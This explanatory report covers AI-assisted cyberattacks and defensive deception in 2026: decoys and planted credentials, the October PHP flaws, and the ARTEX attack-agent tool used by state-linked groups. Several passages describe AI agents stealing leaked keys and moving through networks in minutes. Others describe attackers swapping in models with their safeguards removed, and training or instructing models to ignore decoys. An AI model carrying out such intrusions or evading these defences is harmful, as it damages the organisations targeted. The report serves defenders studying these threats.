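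Patching also takes time. Even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the trade association techUK's summary of the NCSC's 2026 annual review. The review concludes that people cannot find and patch every flaw by hand as fast as machines can discover them.

Automation is harder for defenders than for attackers, because attackers don't care if their agents break something, while a company must first be confident that an agent won't interrupt its business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, therefore expects automated defence to struggle to keep up unless defenders change their approach.

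Software owners also cannot tell how far ahead of attackers they are, because attackers can search a private copy unseen. The policy publication Lawfare reports that open-weight models already help experts search for flaws faster, though they lag behind the best closed models. Australia's signals intelligence agency has warned that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will be many months behind, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

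Attackers can also prepare for known decoys. They could use a published tool to generate thousands of examples and train a model to ignore them. Training may not be necessary, since written instructions were enough in Cordeiro and colleagues' tests of common honeypots. Whether new decoys would restore the defenders' advantage depends on how much they differ from the old ones. Renaming the same fake login, for example, would probably not help for long.

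### Whether deception is only secrecy

A common objection to deception is that it relies on the attacker not knowing how the defence works. Cryptographers try to avoid this by following Kerckhoffs's principle, which says a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The reason is that designs leak and are harder to change than keys.

Anti-fuzzing is a weak long-term defence because someone who learns how a program hides its crashes can permanently remove the protection from that copy and share the unprotected version.

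Planted credentials work better because an attacker may know that a company mixes fake keys with real ones and still be unable to tell them apart. Which keys are fake is a small secret, like a password, and the company can replace the fake keys if it leaks. RedHerring similarly combines a published method with two secret prime numbers, but a secret key protects a decoy only if the rest of the decoy looks ordinary.

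Deception can work better when attackers know about it. In the experiment with professional red-teamers, those who faced decoys and had been warned about deception made the least progress. But when the NCSC ran trials of deception, 90% of participants said they would not reveal publicly that they used it.

The objection is strongest when a company uses deception as a reason to leave a known flaw unpatched, because nothing else protects the flaw once an attacker recognises the decoys.

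### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The discovery of two critical flaws in PHP shows how much an early search by defenders can help. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* gives the timeline, drawing largely on a WIRED report. Researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws and built working exploits in early August, using both AI tools and their own expertise. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the same flaws independently. Cloudflare began blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October.

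Defenders therefore had roughly 11 weeks to prepare, but attackers moved quickly once the news was out. *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some of its online services, and the UK government took 32 of its own offline, mostly as a precaution.

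On 24 October, the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful exploitation. Four days later, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls across four countries and breached a network linked to the US government. Up-to-date servers were still at some risk, because PHP's developers had meanwhile disclosed a related flaw that the patch did not fix.

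If attackers had started looking for the original flaws in early August, a 3.5-month delay would have lasted until about mid-November, more than three weeks after the patch on 21 October. PHP could not easily have used decoys to get that delay, because its public change history would have exposed them. The patch would also have made the decoys irrelevant. Decoys in source code can give developers time to write a patch, but not users time to install it.

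The events provide less evidence about attackers' use of AI. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that it is unclear whether the exploit attempts involved AI.

### Whether a program's flaws run out

If a program has a limited number of flaws, owners who keep searching should eventually find nearly all of them. PHP's record looks discouraging at first. In a 2024 audit that took almost two months, the security firm Quarkslab found 27 weaknesses, 17 of which affected security, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) lists 11 more flaws in May of that year, and Coopersmith's *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (2026) announces another round of fixes that summer. The two critical flaws followed in October.

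These counts do not show how many flaws remain. People were searching harder in 2026 and had better tools, so discoveries could rise even while the number of undiscovered flaws fell. A better method is to compare independent searches. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 30, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which gives a total of about 60. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy ones. The three groups that found the October flaws fit this pattern, but a single overlap is not enough for an estimate.

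Better tools can also make old mistakes exploitable, even if nobody changes the code. In 2024, researchers noticed some of the problems behind the October flaws but considered them too complex to exploit. Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that no attacker, "at least, not a human one," could have used the bug.

New code adds flaws even as searchers remove old ones. Suppose developers introduce ten flaws a month, and searchers find and fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 50, where searchers fix ten a month, as many as developers add. If AI doubles the share that searchers find and fix, the number falls to 25 and stays there. The gain would disappear if developers also used AI to write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes.

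Another approach is to stop developers from introducing certain flaws. Ollie Whitehouse, who helped start anti-fuzzing at BlackBerry's maker, is now chief technology officer of the NCSC. He recommends memory safety, which rules out the errors behind buffer overflows, and containment, which limits the damage from the flaws that remain. Both help even when an attacker knows exactly how they work, but rewriting old software takes years.

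### ARTEX in real intrusions

In autumn 2026, much of the evidence about AI-assisted attacks came from ARTEX, the open-source tool that Roh and colleagues used in their tests. Its author published it on 26 July for authorised security testing. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers were using it in August, and that other users had made more than 12,000 copies of the code by the time the author closed the project in October. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, including the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon.

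The security company CrowdStrike saw a group linked to China use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It confirmed further activity inside only nine of them, though it may have missed some intrusions.

Many of the successful attacks did not involve finding a new flaw. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The group did much better with stolen credentials for cloud applications run by ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT firms. Using four of these, its AI agents signed in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes.

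On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the agency said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. In an earlier forecast of threats to 2027, the agency expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and exploits. That may still happen, and attacks that use unknown flaws are harder to notice, but so far the visible rise comes mostly from faster use of old weaknesses, such as leaked keys.

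The NCSC's yearly figures do not capture this rise, because they stop at the end of August. In the 12 months before that, the agency supported victims in 337 incidents, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The previous year's figures were 429 and 204, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Better AI models had therefore not yet increased the number of serious incidents in the UK.

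Microsoft saw agents search GitHub, a site where developers share code, for leaked keys and immediately try the ones they found. An agent that does this to thousands of projects has little time to check whether a key is bait, so planting fake credentials is more urgent for defenders than planting decoy flaws in source code.

Field evidence that deception works against ARTEX is promising but limited. Microsoft found that honeypots, delays, planted credentials and false signs of success reduced attack traffic and allowed accurate detection, according to *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. The article gives no figures, and Microsoft sells a deception product.

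Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's network of decoy sensors imitated services that run language models. ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests containing records of the agents' own campaigns, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Amazon learned from these records that the largest campaign was stealing keys to AI models and using them to pay for the theft of more keys. This was useful intelligence, but it does not show how many attacks the decoys prevented.

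ARTEX may also be unusually easy to detect. By default, it sends bursts of varied requests and does not conceal its activity. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed" and warns that later ones may be harder to detect. Operators can already replace the model, including with one whose safeguards have been removed, which would make Tracebit's context bombs less effective. ARTEX can also switch to another provider or key when it reaches a usage limit.

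### Minutes to respond

Finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, and AI also speeds up the rest. Microsoft reported on 1 October that AI had cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find login details, move deeper into a network and steal data. In one of its ARTEX cases, an agent went from searching GitHub to taking secrets from a company's cloud storage in five minutes. Storm-0940 sometimes needed almost three hours to gain privileged access.

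A planted credential could raise an alarm early in either case. A security team might be able to investigate within three hours, but five minutes leaves time only for an automatic response. A temporary block like Ghifiardi's fits the NCSC's advice to automate the lowest-risk actions first.

Many companies respond much more slowly than that. In a case at the security company Barracuda, an intruder began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone noticed.

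Attackers may also slow down once they are inside. The Singaporean company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models, and all broke into its test system. At least half then had trouble stealing login details and moving between machines reliably. Decoys at those later steps would have more time to work than decoys at the entrance, though newer models will probably narrow the difference.

### Why few companies use deception

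Deception has gone through several waves of interest since the first honeypots without becoming standard, mainly because security teams have limited attention. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a 2026 briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and others, listed 11 actions for security teams. Deception was ninth, with a suggested start within 90 days, while most of the critical tasks were to begin that same week. A team that always has more urgent work may never get to deception.

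A decoy that raises no alarm for a year is also hard to justify, because the company can't easily tell whether nobody attacked, the attacker avoided the decoy or it had stopped working. Regular tests by the company's own red team would show whether the decoy still works and whether staff respond to the alert.

The NCSC tried to gather better evidence on deception through trials with 121 British organisations. Nurcombe's *Beyond the Perimeter* (2026) reports that deception exposed hidden intrusions and new attacks, but describes the burden on attackers only as a potential benefit. Nurcombe works for Horizon3.ai, which supplied decoys for the trials. The NCSC concluded that deception "can work" but is "not plug-and-play", since organisations have to plan where to put decoys and what they should detect. Most of the organisations thought deception could be valuable, but few had measured what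 it achieved.

Official advice is becoming more favourable to decoys. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its first detailed guide to them in 2026. In May, the US standards institute NIST included them among its stricter protections for sensitive government information, though agencies can choose which of these to adopt. The NCSC's eight-point plan against tools like ARTEX ends by suggesting planted credentials and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The plan begins with identifying systems exposed to the internet, closing off those that needn't be and fixing known weaknesses in the rest.

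A company can add simple decoys without starting a separate project. Some identity and network products now include fake accounts or services, and a team that is already removing old passwords and keys can plant a few fake ones in their place.
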